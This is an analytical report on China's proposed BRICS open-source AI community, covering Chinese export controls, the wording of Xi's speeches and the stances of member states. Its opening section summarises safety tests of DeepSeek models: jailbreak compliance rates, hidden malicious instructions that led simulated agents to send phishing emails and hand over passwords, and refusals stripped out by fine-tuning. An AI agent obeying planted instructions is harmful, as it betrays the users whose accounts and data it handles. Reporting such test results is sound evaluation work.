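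Political training may affect a model's work on unrelated tasks. CrowdStrike, an American security company, reported in November 2025 that it had asked DeepSeek's R1 for computer code thousands of times, sometimes adding irrelevant political details. Without those details, about 19 per cent of the programs had serious security holes. The share rose to 27 per cent when the request mentioned an industrial control system in Tibet. CrowdStrike guessed that training the model to react badly to certain words had made its work worse in general whenever those words came up. It did not think that DeepSeek had planted the flaws.

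DeepSeek's models have also done badly in tests of their safeguards against misuse. In January 2025 researchers from Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania gave R1 fifty harmful requests from a standard set, using an automated method to get round refusals, and R1 complied with all of them. In September CAISI reported that a later version of R1 answered 94 per cent of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak (a way of wording a request to defeat a model's safeguards). The American models tested for comparison answered 8 per cent.

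CAISI also tested agents, which are models that carry out tasks on their own, such as sorting a person's email. It hid malicious instructions in the material the agents read. Agents running on the DeepSeek model were twelve times as likely to follow these instructions as agents running on leading American models, and in the simulation some sent phishing emails or handed over passwords. For a government office that wants to automate its correspondence, this is a more serious concern than a chatbot's answers about Taiwan.

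In its 2025 *Nature* paper on R1, DeepSeek rated the model's own safety as moderate, about level with an OpenAI model from May 2024, and reported that safety was much better with its separate risk-control system switched on. That system filters requests and answers in DeepSeek's own service, so anyone who downloads the weights has to build a substitute. The Cisco results also show that the problem isn't unique to Chinese models, since Meta's largest Llama model complied with 96 per cent of the same requests.

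The Chinese government rejects such criticism more broadly. In October 2026 the United States ordered its federal civilian agencies to stop using Chinese AI products. According to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026), China's commerce ministry replied that Chinese AI companies had consistently been committed to safe and reliable services for users worldwide. CAISI is part of the US government, which has an interest in the outcome. But anyone who doubts its findings can download the same weights and repeat the tests, which outsiders can't do in the same way with a closed model. The published safeguard tests are more than a year old, and a BRICS community could usefully run them on current models in its members' languages.

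### Why nobody can recall released weights

A company that runs a closed model on its own servers can correct faults overnight, watch for misuse and ban customers. It loses these powers over a model once it publishes the weights, because the files sit on thousands of machines, work without contacting the developer, and can be copied by anyone who has them. A government can order website operators in its own country to take the model down, but it can't order a university in São Paulo to delete its copy. A developer that releases a model under Apache 2.0 also can't withdraw permission to use it, because the licence grants perpetual and irrevocable rights to users who keep to its terms.

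This permanence is the main attraction for a ministry that depends on the model, but it is also the main risk. Perplexity removed R1's political refusals with further training, and a criminal can remove a model's refusal to write malicious software in much the same way. So whoever decides on a release has to be comfortable with what the model could do without its safeguards.

### The debate in Beijing

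Chinese officials began to weigh that risk seriously in 2026. In May a group of legal experts discussed how to regulate open-source AI and proposed three tiers, according to a summary in an official journal of the Supreme People's Court. Developers of basic tools would only have to file a notice, developers of more advanced technology would face a security review, and the most sensitive frontier models would be barred from public release or limited to use within China.

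The commerce ministry then discussed the question with the companies. Potkin (2026), in *Exclusive-Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models*, reported for Reuters that the ministry had led meetings over the previous month with Alibaba, ByteDance, Z.ai and others, and that officials from the state planning agency had also attended. Her sources said the participants discussed limiting foreign access to the most advanced models, both open and closed, though the limits might apply only to future models. Officials also discussed treating the theft of AI technology as a national security offence and restricting who may fund AI start-ups.

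Her sources described two motives. Beijing had come to see advanced AI as a national asset that should not leave the country. In April it had ordered Meta to undo its $2 billion purchase of Manus, a start-up with Chinese founders. Officials were also deeply worried that Washington might use Anthropic's Mythos, a model unusually good at exploiting software flaws, against China.

Attackers could also use open Chinese models to hack Chinese systems. Webster thought this risk was more likely to trigger a clampdown, and gave less weight to the popular theory that the Communist Party fears dissidents using open models. China already checks the identity of people who go online and monitors the platforms they use, so a dissident with a good model would still have trouble reaching a large audience unnoticed.

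According to Webster, Beijing had so far judged the hacking risk acceptable. An assessment by the American and British governments rated recent Chinese models well behind in offensive cyber skills. CAISI gave the estimate for K3 a wider margin of error than the others because it was based on a single benchmark of 41 tasks in exploiting software flaws.

Outside analysts disagreed about where the debate would lead. *China's AI rise is powered by open-weight models* (Shen, 2026) reported warnings in early July that policy might soon change, as models such as Z.ai's GLM-5.2 closed in on the best American ones. Xi then praised open source at the Shanghai conference, and some observers considered the matter settled. Webster disagreed, noting that Xi's next piece of advice in the speech was to keep AI secure and controllable. Trivium China, a research firm, expected Beijing to stay committed to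 open source while tightening supervision of the companies.

### The October rules

Xi made his BRICS offer while that question was still open. On 16 October, 33 days later, the commerce and science ministries published a draft list of 40 technologies whose export they planned to ban or restrict. Of the 40 in the official announcement, MOFCOM's *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026), 23 concern AI, including large models, agents and computing clusters. The public had until 15 November to comment.

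A registration requirement took effect immediately. Until the final list is in force, a company must register before it exports anything on the draft list, and state the recipient, country, intended use and expected price. The form is plainly meant for sales to a known buyer and does not fit well with a model that anyone can download for free.

The draft is milder on open models than the July reports had suggested. Technology that is already public through open-source release or academic papers falls outside the controls. A commerce ministry spokesperson said in published answers that open-sourcing listed AI technology would qualify for automatic licences, so a company could in effect file and export straight away. The bans cover, for example, AI that generates and mutates malicious code. AI that helps find software vulnerabilities would be restricted, so exporting it would need a licence.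 Companies must judge for themselves whether a technology is on the list, which won't be easy for vulnerability-finding AI because a model that writes good code can usually look for flaws in code too.

More detail came from a social media account with links to the state broadcaster, as described by Stan (2026), in *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use*. The list would ban the export of large models that companies had trained on "core data", China's legal term for the data most important to national security. For other large models it sets three thresholds:

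- more than 10^26 arithmetic operations in training;
- more than 2 trillion parameters (another word for weights);
- capability among the top ten in the world.

K3 is well above the second threshold and, based on its July rankings, also meets the third. It is exempt because Moonshot had already released it, but a successor of the same size would not be. According to the same account, DeepSeek and MiniMax, another Chinese developer, had completed the registration by late October and obtained the right to open-source their technology and license it abroad.

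The ministry insisted that the revision was routine and not aimed at any country. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) quoted Chinese analysts who supported this, saying that a country which once mainly imported technology now has some of its own to protect. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) described the list as part of China's contest with Washington. Both accounts can be true, and either way the most capable Chinese models must now go through a ministry licensing procedure before release. The licence is automatic, but officials could stop granting it automatically. The columnist Catherine Thorbecke, in The Straits Times' *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (2026), concluded that Beijing was not cutting off the supply but was making clear that it could.

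On 2 November, China Briefing's *China Technology Export Controls* (2026) still described the controls as proposed. The ministries do not appear to have published a final list by early December, so registration was the only new duty in force.

### What the curbs would mean for a BRICS community

A community that opened under these rules could host every Chinese model already released publicly, including K3. Access to new releases would be less certain. If Beijing held back the next generation, members would keep the models they had, but a model eight months behind the best would fall a year behind and then two. Ministries would probably notice this first in security work, where they would be using old models to defend against attackers with new ones.

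Under the rules, a Chinese company that installs a restricted model in another country is exporting it and needs a licence, though an automatic one may be available if the company uses its own cloud servers there. Providing access over the internet to a model that stays on the company's servers does not count as an export. If a restricted model has not been released openly, remote access is therefore the easiest arrangement for a Chinese supplier, but it also leaves a foreign ministry most dependent on that supplier, which receives the ministry's data and can end the service. Open release avoids this problem because a ministry can install public weights without asking anyone.

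The spokesperson also promised more "convenience and support" for exports that WAICO members need for training, technology sharing and joint rule-making. The answers did not mention BRICS, although Xi had made his offer only a month earlier. India, Egypt and the United Arab Emirates had not signed the WAICO agreement when the BRICS leaders met in New Delhi. They can still download public weights. But if the final list keeps this preference for WAICO members, a Chinese company may find it easier to send restricted technology to Ethiopia than to India.

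## What Xi proposed in New Delhi on 12 and 13 September 2026

Xi spoke twice at the summit, about a month before those export rules appeared, and made proposals on AI both times. On Saturday 12 September he called for more open-source cooperation, invited BRICS countries to join WAICO and proposed an initiative on AI in industry. On Sunday he put forward five initiatives, starting with the open-source community. He gave AI one paragraph of the first speech and only a few sentences of the second, so the meaning of his proposals often depends on single words, and the Chinese and English versions don't always match.

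### Saturday: open source, WAICO and industry

Xi asked BRICS to be a "pioneer" in innovation, peace, exchanges between civilisations and the reform of global governance. Most of his remarks on innovation were about AI. He said members should keep the initiative in their own hands and "encourage open source, openness, collaboration and sharing", in the wording of *President Xi Jinping Attends Session I of the 18th BRICS Summit* (2026), an English summary posted by the Chinese embassy in Sierra Leone. He had given the same advice in Shanghai in July.

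In the Chinese text, Xi then mentioned WAICO together with an international AI application cooperation centre that China was building for BRICS countries and others, and welcomed BRICS countries to take part. The embassy's summary and Xinhua's *Xi says BRICS world's most influential platform for emerging markets cooperation* (2026) mentioned only a welcome into WAICO. India, Egypt and the United Arab Emirates, which had not signed the WAICO agreement, could read the Chinese version as an invitation to use the centre without joining WAICO. Xi did not say where the centre was or whether it had opened.

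Both English summaries also omitted Xi's sharpest line, that "decoupling" would not stop BRICS countries from developing and that a "small yard with high fences" would only confine its builders and divide the world. The Biden administration had used "small yard, high fence" to describe its policy of tightly guarding a short list of critical technologies. Xi was therefore presenting openness as the alternative to American controls, less than five weeks before his ministries published draft controls of their own.

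Later in the speech he criticised countries that quit international bodies or "start a separate stove", a Chinese idiom for setting up a rival arrangement. Critics could also call WAICO a rival arrangement, as it is not a UN body.

The new proposal that day was a BRICS initiative on "AI-empowered new industrialization", which is already the name of a domestic programme in China. In *关于组织开展人工智能赋能新型工业化典型应用案例征集工作的通知* (2024), the industry ministry asked for examples of AI used in design, production, maintenance or management across ten manufacturing industries, from steel and chemicals to cars and electronics. A steelworks, for example, might use AI to predict when a furnace will need repair. The ministry also sought chips, industrial models, datasets and testing tools.

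A year later, the ministry announced a competition under the same heading in *关于开展2025年人工智能产业及赋能新型工业化创新任务揭榜挂帅工作的通知* (2025), and accepted entries only from organisations registered in China. A BRICS version would need different rules, but Xi did not propose any. He said only that China wanted more joint results in research and application, and closer cooperation on industrial and supply chains.

Zhao argued that BRICS is well placed for this because AI produces growth only when it is used in factories, fields, hospitals and supply chains, and BRICS has many of all four. That is reasonable, but having factories is not enough. A steelworks, for example, needs sensors on its furnaces, a steady power supply and records of past breakdowns before a model can predict the next one.

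### Sunday: five initiatives

The second speech was mostly about world politics. Xi supported reform of the World Trade Organization, asked for a larger voice for developing countries in international finance, and urged governments to agree sooner on a global framework for governing AI. The five initiatives came near the end. The official English version is *Full text of Chinese President Xi Jinping's speech at Session II* (2026).

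| Initiative | What Xi offered | How he committed China |
|---|---|---|
| Open source and inclusive AI | The open-source community, cooperation on large language models, seminars and training courses, an "open ecosystem" | China "will be a pioneer in establishing" the community |
| Trade and investment | A partnership of special economic zones; a forum on trade in services in 2027 | China "proposes" the partnership and "will hold" the forum |
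| Digital industry | A cloud platform, digital skills training, technological exchange | China "will push for" the platform |
| Intelligent manufacturing | Help with smart factories and with standards | China "stands ready to assist" |
| Science and technology talent | An alliance for training engineers; a youth exchange programme | China "proposes" the alliance and "will launch" the exchange |

The verbs in the Chinese text differ in the same way, and the differences seem deliberate. A partnership of economic zones needs other countries to contribute zones, so China could only propose one. China can build an AI community alone, and Xi used the plain future tense for it. The community is therefore one of the firmer promises on the list, but only the forum on trade in services has a date, which falls in the year China chairs BRICS.

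### "Take the lead"

Xi said in Chinese that China would 率先建设 the community. 建设 means "build", and 率先 means to act before others do, as when one city is the first to ban plastic bags and hopes the rest will follow. 率先 is usually translated as "take the lead", which is correct but can also mean "be in charge" in English. Chinese has other words for that, such as 牵头, which is used for the organisation that heads a joint project. The official English version uses "pioneer", which is clumsy but closer to what Xi said.

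Xi said that China would start building, but he did not claim the right to direct other members' work on open-source AI. The builder of a platform usually ends up running it, so his wording does little to settle who will be in charge. Several news outlets reported that China would lead the work. *КНР возглавит в БРИКС работу по созданию зоны технологий ИИ* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Vesti, used a verb that means "will head".

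### A section, a zone or a community

Xi proposed a 开源专区. 开源 means "open source", and 专区 means an area set aside for one purpose. The official English version uses "open source community" instead. These terms could describe three quite different projects.

A dedicated section of a platform is a set of pages on a larger website. The website's operator chooses the models, writes the rules and can close the section, while developers from member countries are users. A physical zone would have land, buildings and perhaps a data centre, with special rules on tax or data for the companies inside. It would cost far more, and the law of the country where it stood would apply. A self-governing community consists mainly of people. At the Apache Software Foundation, for example, an American non-profit that looks after hundreds of open-source programs, volunteers earn a say in running a project by contributing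 good work to it, and their employers can't buy one.

Suppose an engineer in Addis Ababa finds that a model splits Amharic words in the wrong places, and she writes a correction. She could report the fault and post her own version on a dedicated section of a Chinese platform, but the developer would decide whether to change the original. In a self-governing community, she could become one of the people who approve changes. A physical zone would help her only if her employer had an office there or could use its computers.

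The evidence suggests that 专区 here means a section of a website. The word is commonly used that way. For example, the site of Caixin, a Chinese business magazine that reprinted the speech in *习近平就推进“大金砖合作”提出人工智能开源普惠等五项倡议* (2026), links to a 专区 for reporting harmful content online. In his next proposal, Xi used a different term, 特殊经济区, for special economic zones, which are physical places. A physical site is still possible, and China could attach an office or a training centre to the web pages.

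The word "community" in the English text does not necessarily imply self-government. Xi did not use 开源社区, the ordinary Chinese term for an open-source community, and Chinese officials often use that term to mean a platform. In *上海市经济信息化委关于征集本市2025年度人工智能开源社区与开源产品的通知* (2025), Shanghai's economy and information technology commission invited such communities to apply for recognition. It described them as platforms that provide model libraries, datasets and other open-source services. An applicant had to be a legal entity registered in the city, with a professional team to run the site and at least 10,000 registered developers, or 1,000 in a specialised field. The commission did not require elections or votes. A translator with this kind of community in mind could fairly use "community" for a section of a website.

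Readers of the news got several versions:

- Raj, in an Indian daily, had China planning to "support the creation" of a community, which makes China sound more like a sponsor than the builder.
- Hindustan Times' *China will lead creation of open source AI for Brics* (2026) left out the zone and the community altogether. From the headline, a reader could expect China to develop a new AI system for the group.
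- Vesti used both "zone" and площадка, a Russian word for a site, a venue or an online platform.
- 商傳媒's *中國領銜金磚國家開源 AI 倡議 抗衡美國科技壟斷* (2026), a Taiwanese report, chose 社群, a community of people.
- The summary of Stan's article has a "China-led open-source AI bloc", a phrase that suggests a political grouping with members and obligations.

Timing may be part of the reason. Xinhua published the Chinese text nearly two hours before the English one. If Xinhua's timestamps are in Beijing time, Vesti's report went online about 25 minutes before the English text, so its writer would have had to work from the Chinese or from an interpreter. But Euronews still used "zone" the next morning. "Bloc" is the most misleading of these terms, because Xi did not require anyone to join WAICO or give up American models to use the community.

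### Models, courses and an "open ecosystem"

After proposing the community, Xi promised to support cooperation in developing and applying large language models. The cost of such work varies widely. Training a new model together from scratch would be expensive and would require a large computing cluster, a team of specialists and an agreement on whose texts to use. Fine-tuning an existing Chinese model for languages it handles badly would cost less. Applying a model can be as simple as connecting one to a tax office's website to answer questions about forms.

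"Support" is just as vague. It could mean chips, money or engineers, or only encouragement to companies that already want the business. Xi also did not say who would own the results. If Ethiopian archives supplied the Amharic text for a joint model, for example, it is unclear whether the Chinese partner could use that text in its commercial products, or whether anyone would publish the finished weights.

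Xi next promised specialised AI seminars and training courses. The Chinese term, 专题研修培训, covers both study sessions and practical training, and China's foreign aid programme uses the first half of it for short seminars for visiting officials. As with the training places he pledged in July, the value of the courses depends heavily on how long they last. Xi did not give their length, the number of places, the language of instruction or the entry requirements.

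Xi said that China had trained more than 200,000 people in five years under the Global Development Initiative, which it launched in 2021 to promote development projects. In July, he had promised developing countries 5,000 places on AI courses, also over five years, which is about one-fortieth of that number. China has the means to run many more AI courses than it has promised, though finding good teachers for the technical ones would be harder than finding venues.

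The last item, "an open ecosystem for AI", is the vaguest. In the technology business, an ecosystem is the software that works with a product, the companies that sell services for it and the developers who know how to use it. Xi called this ecosystem 开放 ("open"), not 开源 ("open-source"), so it could include closed models that customers use over the internet, as well as Chinese chips and cloud services. That could leave a ministry with free models that run best on one country's equipment. The phrase could also mean that tools from any country work together, which would give a ministry more freedom to change suppliers.

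The initiative's name is similarly ambiguous. The Chinese word translated as "inclusive", 普惠, refers to benefits that reach everyone. It is best known from the phrase for "inclusive finance", meaning affordable banking for people whom banks tend to neglect. The English word might suggest that anyone can join or have a say, but Xi was promising wide access to the technology, which China could provide while making all the decisions.

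### Computing, factory standards and engineers

Three of the other initiatives could affect members' use of AI as much as the community. The cloud platform matters most, because it might supply the computing power that Xi didn't mention in the open-source initiative. A ministry that can't afford two servers for the largest open model could rent time on shared ones.

It is doubtful that Xi meant a platform that rents out computing. The Chinese text calls it a "digital industry cloud platform", while the English text calls it a "digital ecosystem" platform. Xi listed its activities as skills training, technological exchange and what the English text calls "industrial alignment", which in Chinese usually means bringing together companies that might do business. A website with a list of suppliers could support all of these. If the platform does rent out computing, members will need to know where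 the servers are and who runs them.

A Chinese precedent suggests that the suppliers would be Chinese companies. In *关于征集面向金砖国家的先进适用技术和解决方案的有关要求* (2025), a centre under the industry ministry asked companies to submit technology for BRICS markets, including AI, smart-manufacturing and cloud services. Applicants had to be registered in China, own the intellectual property and want to sell in BRICS countries. The centre said it wanted to help Chinese companies expand abroad and become more competitive. It also asked for products that were cheap to install and quick to show results, which would appeal to buyers too. If officials fill the cloud platform in the same way, the other members will mainly be customers.

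Under the manufacturing initiative, Xi offered to help BRICS countries build smart factories, where sensors and software adjust production as it runs. He also offered to help them develop "standards and norms", or a "system" of them in the Chinese text. Machines in a smart factory can work together only if they report data such as temperature and speed in a common format. If an Egyptian textile mill adopts a format that only Chinese suppliers use, it will need adapters or new software whenever it buys a machine from Germany or India. An international standard would make it easier to buy from different suppliers. A country that equips the factories is well placed to write the first draft of the standards, but Xi did not say who would write them or whether they would be international.

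The Chinese text also says China would give this help "through implementing the initiative", a phrase missing from the English. Xi may have meant the industrialization initiative from the day before, which would make the smart factories its first concrete project, or he may equally have meant the manufacturing initiative itself.

Under the fifth initiative, an alliance would train engineers jointly, and members would recognise one another's standards of competence, so that Brazil, for example, could accept an engineer's Ethiopian qualification. China, India and South Africa already belong to the Washington Accord, under which their national bodies recognise one another's accredited engineering degrees, so a BRICS scheme would add most for members outside that agreement. It could also influence which tools engineers learn, because a course built around Chinese industrial software produces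 graduates who are used to it. Xi spoke of engineers in general and did not promise any places for AI specialists.

### What the speeches left out

The two speeches give so little detail about the community that very different projects would all fulfil the promise, though a head of state with a few minutes to speak can't be expected to cover details such as licence terms.

| Missing detail | The closest Xi came to it |
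|---|---|
| Budget | Nothing |
| Opening date | "Will", with no year |
| Host | China, but no ministry, company or city |
| Members | "BRICS", with no word on partner countries |
| Licence terms | "Open source", undefined |
| Governance | China builds it; nothing on who then runs it |
| Safety rules | A general wish for AI "for good" and for a global framework |

Chinese authorities ask for much more when they fund such projects at home, and the BRICS community as Xi described it would not yet meet Guangdong province's requirements for a grant. Guangdong's industry department (2025) required open-source AI and robotics communities to have a mature organisational structure and a system for checking that content complied with the rules, according to its advance notice of the grants. Communities also had to host their code on a public platform, under licences that guarantee free use, modification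 and distribution.

China has several bodies that could host the community. Organisers of a July 2025 forum on BRICS cooperation in Shanghai launched a BRICS AI Industry Collaboration Network, and open-source ecosystems were on the agenda, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *Key alliances launched to boost China-BRICS AI cooperation* (2025). Other candidates are the industry ministry's BRICS innovation base, which Xi announced in 2020, and the application cooperation centre he mentioned on 12 September. Xi did not connect the community to any of them, or to WAICO.

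No Chinese ministry appears to have filled these gaps by early December 2026. Three days after the second speech, the state news agency published a commentary on Xi's AI proposals, *让新兴技术照亮共同繁荣之路* (2026). It repeated the promises almost word for word and praised China for turning advanced technology into public goods, but named no host, date or budget. One of its photographs shows an exhibit for a Chinese-made cluster of 100,000 AI chips, but Xi had not offered the other members computing time on such a system.

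## The New Delhi Declaration and the responses of members other than India

The BRICS leaders adopted the New Delhi Declaration before Xi described the community, so it is poor evidence of what they thought of his proposal. It is better evidence of how much they could agree on about AI in general, and perhaps of how they viewed WAICO, which was already two months old.

### What the leaders agreed on AI

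AI takes up a small part of the declaration, which has 140 paragraphs according to Sputnik Türkiye's *140 maddelik BRICS sonuç bildirgesinin tam metni* (2026). Stan reported that the leaders recognised AI's opportunities and wanted countries to work together on access to AI resources and to keep the technology safe, secure, inclusive and reliable. "AI resources" could mean chips, data, models or trained people, and the wording doesn't oblige any member to supply them.

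The leaders were more specific about digital public infrastructure, the shared systems for identity, payments and data exchange on which governments and companies can build services. They welcomed work on a BRICS repository for such systems and on pilot projects, according to *India shows way forward on multipolar digital economy at BRICS Summit* (2026), IANS's summary of a commentary by Tuhu Nugraha in Modern Diplomacy. Nugraha thought the approach suited BRICS because each country could connect its systems to the others' and still control its own. Common interfaces are easier to agree on than common laws, especially for governments that differ so much in politics and technology.

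A repository is a shared collection of digital tools, so the leaders had endorsed something a little like Xi's community the day before he proposed it. But India was the chair, and digital public infrastructure is one of its favourite projects. The leaders also declared full support for China's chairmanship in 2027, as Zhang reported. Members routinely give the next chair this support, so it isn't evidence of their views on AI.

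At Rio the leaders had explicitly backed open-source AI, as Cardoso reported in *BRICS calls for open source for technology in a statement on AI* (2025). Their statement encouraged "resource-efficient, specialized, and open foundational models", meaning general-purpose models that developers adapt to particular tasks. The leaders also supported scrutiny and auditing of AI systems, and said that the development of technical standards must involve specialised UN agencies. They highlighted the statement in the fourth paragraph of their main declaration, alongside a framework on climate finance (BRICS, 2025).

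The line on standards is awkward for China because WAICO, which is not a UN body, also has technical standards among its functions. A member that would rather leave this work to UN agencies can quote a text that China accepted.

The New Delhi passages that reporters picked out shifted the emphasis to access, reliability and national control. Neither Zhang nor Stan quoted a line on open source. In the English text that El Ciudadano published, the leaders reaffirmed "the central role of the UN in the international system", but that sentence concerns world affairs as a whole. In October, representatives of the members' parliaments met in New Delhi and also supported equitable access to AI for the Global South, according to IANS's *BRICS meet backs agenda for sustainable growth, equitable access to AI* (2026).

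### Whether the silence was a rebuff

Stan described a defeat, writing that Xi's pitch "did not carry the room". Other accounts were more careful. BRICS Information Sharing & Exchanging Platform's *Xi pitches AI vision at BRICS summit as China competes with U.S*, a summary of a Japan Times report, says the leaders "did not explicitly endorse" it, which would also be accurate if nobody had asked them to.

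Xi announced the community after negotiators had finished the declaration's text, so he didn't need anyone's consent, but he also gave up the chance to obtain it. Officials negotiate a BRICS declaration over months, and China could have shown the proposal to the other delegations beforehand and asked for a sentence of support. It isn't known whether it did. The dispute that reporters described in the final talks was between Iran and the United Arab Emirates over the Middle East.

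Leaving WAICO out of the declaration would be more significant, since 29 countries had signed the organisation's founding agreement eight weeks before the summit. Neither Stan nor the Japan Times summary reported any mention of it in the declaration. In paragraph 20 of Xinhua's Chinese text, the leaders praised China for removing tariffs on goods from the 53 African countries with which it has diplomatic relations, so they could have welcomed WAICO in the same way if every member had been willing.

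The declaration may have omitted WAICO because its AI language was older than the organisation, rather than as a rebuff. When the foreign ministers met in May, they spoke of AI's opportunities for economic growth and sustainable development and of cooperation to make AI resources more accessible, according to The Mainstream's *BRICS outlines major digital strategy focused on AI, cybersecurity and connectivity*. The September wording is very similar. Negotiators like to reuse wording that has already survived one round, because any change lets other delegations reopen the paragraph. This doesn't fully explain the omission, as China had proposed WAICO in July 2025 and its diplomats had eight weeks after the signing to suggest an extra line.

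The consensus rule may explain more. India, Egypt and the Emirates had not signed the WAICO agreement, and an objection from any of them could have kept WAICO out of the declaration. India also had its own reasons to want a bland text. Chatham House's *The India–China reset will continue at the BRICS summit* (2026) says that India, as chair, played down the more controversial parts of the BRICS agenda and presented the group as non-Western without being anti-Western. The paper's example is the campaign to reduce the use of the dollar, but endorsing a Chinese-led AI organisation would have caused India a similar difficulty. No country had yet ratified the WAICO agreement, so the leaders would also have been welcoming a body that did not legally exist.

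Seven of the ten undisputed members had signed, so the group as a whole is very unlikely to have rejected WAICO. More probably, one or more of the other three were cautious, or China chose not to press the matter at a summit hosted by India. The 2027 declaration will be a much better test because China will have chaired BRICS for a year. If the leaders still don't mention the community then, timing will be an unlikely explanation.

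The best guide to how most members might use the community is what they had signed, built or bought before Xi proposed it.

### Brazil

Brazil signed the WAICO agreement in July and, as chair in 2025, had steered the Rio statement on AI to adoption, so it has no obvious objection in principle to Xi's offer. The question in Brazil is what the country would gain. BRICS Information Sharing & Exchanging Platform's *China Wants to Expand Open AI in BRICS* summarises an article on this from the technology site Canaltech.

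The article reported Luca Belli's argument that Brazil should help shape the initiative. Belli directs the Center for Technology and Society at the law school FGV Direito Rio and coordinates CyberBRICS, a project that studies the members' digital policies. He doesn't speak for the government, but his advice makes sense while much about the community remains undecided. A country that joins early can argue about which licences qualify, who may change the Portuguese version of a model card and where the servers are located. Once a Chinese operator has set these rules and thousands of developers have got used to them, Brazil could only accept them or stay away.

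According to the article, open models could help Brazilian researchers and companies develop applications, but how much would depend on which components the developers share and on the terms of use. Brazil would also need its own computing infrastructure, data, digital security and skilled people. Belli has made a similar case in his academic work on "AI sovereignty", which lists computing power, reliable electricity, connectivity, data governance and cybersecurity among the things a country needs to control the technology it uses.

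Brazil has a budget for some of this. Its national AI plan for 2024 to 2028 foresees about R$23 billion of investment, roughly $4 billion when the government presented it. The largest share, nearly R$14 billion, is for innovation in companies. About R$5.8 billion is for infrastructure and development, including a more powerful national supercomputer, and a little over R$1 billion is for training people. The infrastructure money would buy more than a thousand of the two-server systems that could run Kimi K3 at 4 bits, but it also has to pay for research and the supercomputer.

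The plan includes Portuguese-language models, which Brazilians already have some experience building. Maritaca AI, a company in Campinas, made its early Sabiá models by training existing open models further on Portuguese text. Its researchers reported clear gains for 3 per cent or less of the original training budget. They published the weights of Sabiá-7B, which builds on Meta's first LLaMA model, while customers use the company's later flagship models over the internet. Brazil could do the same with a Chinese model without waiting for the community. A community could add Portuguese text, test questions and computing time if China or other members agreed to share them.

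### South Africa

President Cyril Ramaphosa brought an AI proposal of his own to New Delhi. He asked BRICS to establish "an international mechanism for the independent scientific evaluation of AI", according to Xinhua's *South Africa calls for inclusive BRICS AI framework* (2026), which took the remarks from South Africa's public broadcaster. He wanted four things to go with it:

- principles for meaningful human control;
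- mandatory reporting of serious incidents;
- safeguards that become stronger as models become more capable;
- investment in developing countries' own AI capacity.

Ramaphosa's proposal for independent testing of models is relevant to Xi's offer to distribute them, although it was not a reply to Xi and the report contains no comment from Ramaphosa on the community. The community could use such a mechanism, because a health ministry choosing between two free models would benefit from test results that neither developer had produced.

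The two proposals would be harder to combine for the most capable models. If safeguards have to grow with capability, keeping the weights private may eventually be the only adequate one, because nobody can recall weights after release. Mandatory incident reporting is also difficult with open models, since the developer often doesn't know who is running its model or what went wrong. Hospitals, banks and other users would have to report incidents instead, which is workable but would miss users who don't want to be noticed.

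Members would also have to negotiate what "independent" means, since Chinese companies built most of the models in question and BRICS has no permanent secretariat to employ evaluators. The UN General Assembly created an independent scientific panel on AI in August 2025, but its job is to assess published research, not to run tests. A BRICS mechanism could run them if members gave it staff, computers and access to models before release. The value of Ramaphosa's proposal, like that of Xi's, would depend on details that a summit speech can't provide.

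South Africa signed the WAICO agreement in July. Its best-known open model is InkubaLM, which the Johannesburg company Lelapa AI released in 2024 for five African languages, including isiZulu and isiXhosa. The model's 0.4 billion weights take up less than a gigabyte of memory at 16 bits, so it runs on an ordinary laptop. Lelapa chose a licence that excludes commercial use, so InkubaLM would not count as open source under the Open Source Initiative's definition. A BRICS community that adopted that definition would have to exclude InkubaLM, one of the few African models made for African languages.

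### Russia and Iran

Vladimir Putin announced his own BRICS network for AI in December 2024, nearly two years before Xi's speech, at a Moscow conference organised by Sber, Russia's largest bank. The AI Alliance Network would bring together national associations and development institutions from BRICS and other interested countries to promote joint research and help members find markets for their products. On paper, both proposals include cooperation on models, but Putin's is an alliance of associations rather than a site where engineers download files.

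Within weeks Putin had also instructed the government and Sber to work more closely with China on AI research. Alexander Vedyakhin, a senior Sber executive, said in February 2025 that the bank planned joint projects with Chinese researchers. Russia signed the WAICO agreement too, so it has backed both its own network and China's organisation.

Among companies in member states other than China, Sber may have the most to contribute to a shared collection. In November 2025 it published a preview of GigaChat 3 Ultra, a model with 702 billion weights, under the MIT licence. The model is slightly larger than DeepSeek R1 and requires about 1,400 gigabytes of memory at 16 bits per weight. Sber said it had trained the model from scratch, with particular attention to Russian. T-Bank, a competitor, built T-Pro 2.0 more cheaply by further training a Qwen model with 32 billion weights.

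The two banks' choices correspond to a tension in Putin's position. He has argued that Russia can't accept critical dependence on foreign models because models spread values and shape how people think. That argument applies to Chinese models too, but open weights reduce the problem, because a Russian company can change a model's behaviour and keep running it if relations with China deteriorate. The community would be most useful to Russia as a source of models for companies that can't afford Sber's approach, and as a place to publish Russian models beyond the reach of American sanctions.

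Iran has even stronger reasons to want a platform outside American jurisdiction, because its developers face sanctions on software services as well as chips. It signed the WAICO agreement on 31 July. In March 2025 Iranian officials presented a prototype of a national AI platform, which they said used open-source technology and could keep working if the country lost its internet connection. The Iranian company Part AI has published Dorna, a Persian model built on Meta's Llama 3. Iranians already adapt American open models despite the sanctions, which illustrates how little control anyone has over published weights.

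The community Xi described would not address the larger problem for Russia and Iran, which is a shortage of advanced chips. He offered models, courses and cooperation, and China has too few advanced chips for its own companies. If the digital cloud platform he proposed separately included computing time, Russian and Iranian users would probably be among the first to ask for it, and Chinese operators would have to consider their own exposure to American sanctions.

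### The United Arab Emirates and Egypt

The Emirates needs the community less than any other member except China. Its government-funded Technology Innovation Institute released Falcon 40B in 2023, when most leading models were closed, and soon put it under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence. G42 and its partners followed with Jais, a model for Arabic and English. In December 2025 the Abu Dhabi university behind K2 Think published the 70-billion-weight model K2-V2 with its training code and data. Most of the well-known Chinese releases include the weights but not the data, so the Emirates could set the BRICS community's standard for openness.

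The United Arab Emirates also depends on American hardware. In May 2025 Donald Trump and the Emirati president, Mohamed bin Zayed, presented plans for a five-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi. G42 is building the first gigawatt for a group that includes OpenAI, Oracle and Nvidia. In November 2025 the US Commerce Department authorised G42 to receive the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips, subject to security and reporting requirements. G42 had already moved away from Chinese equipment before Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in it in 2024.

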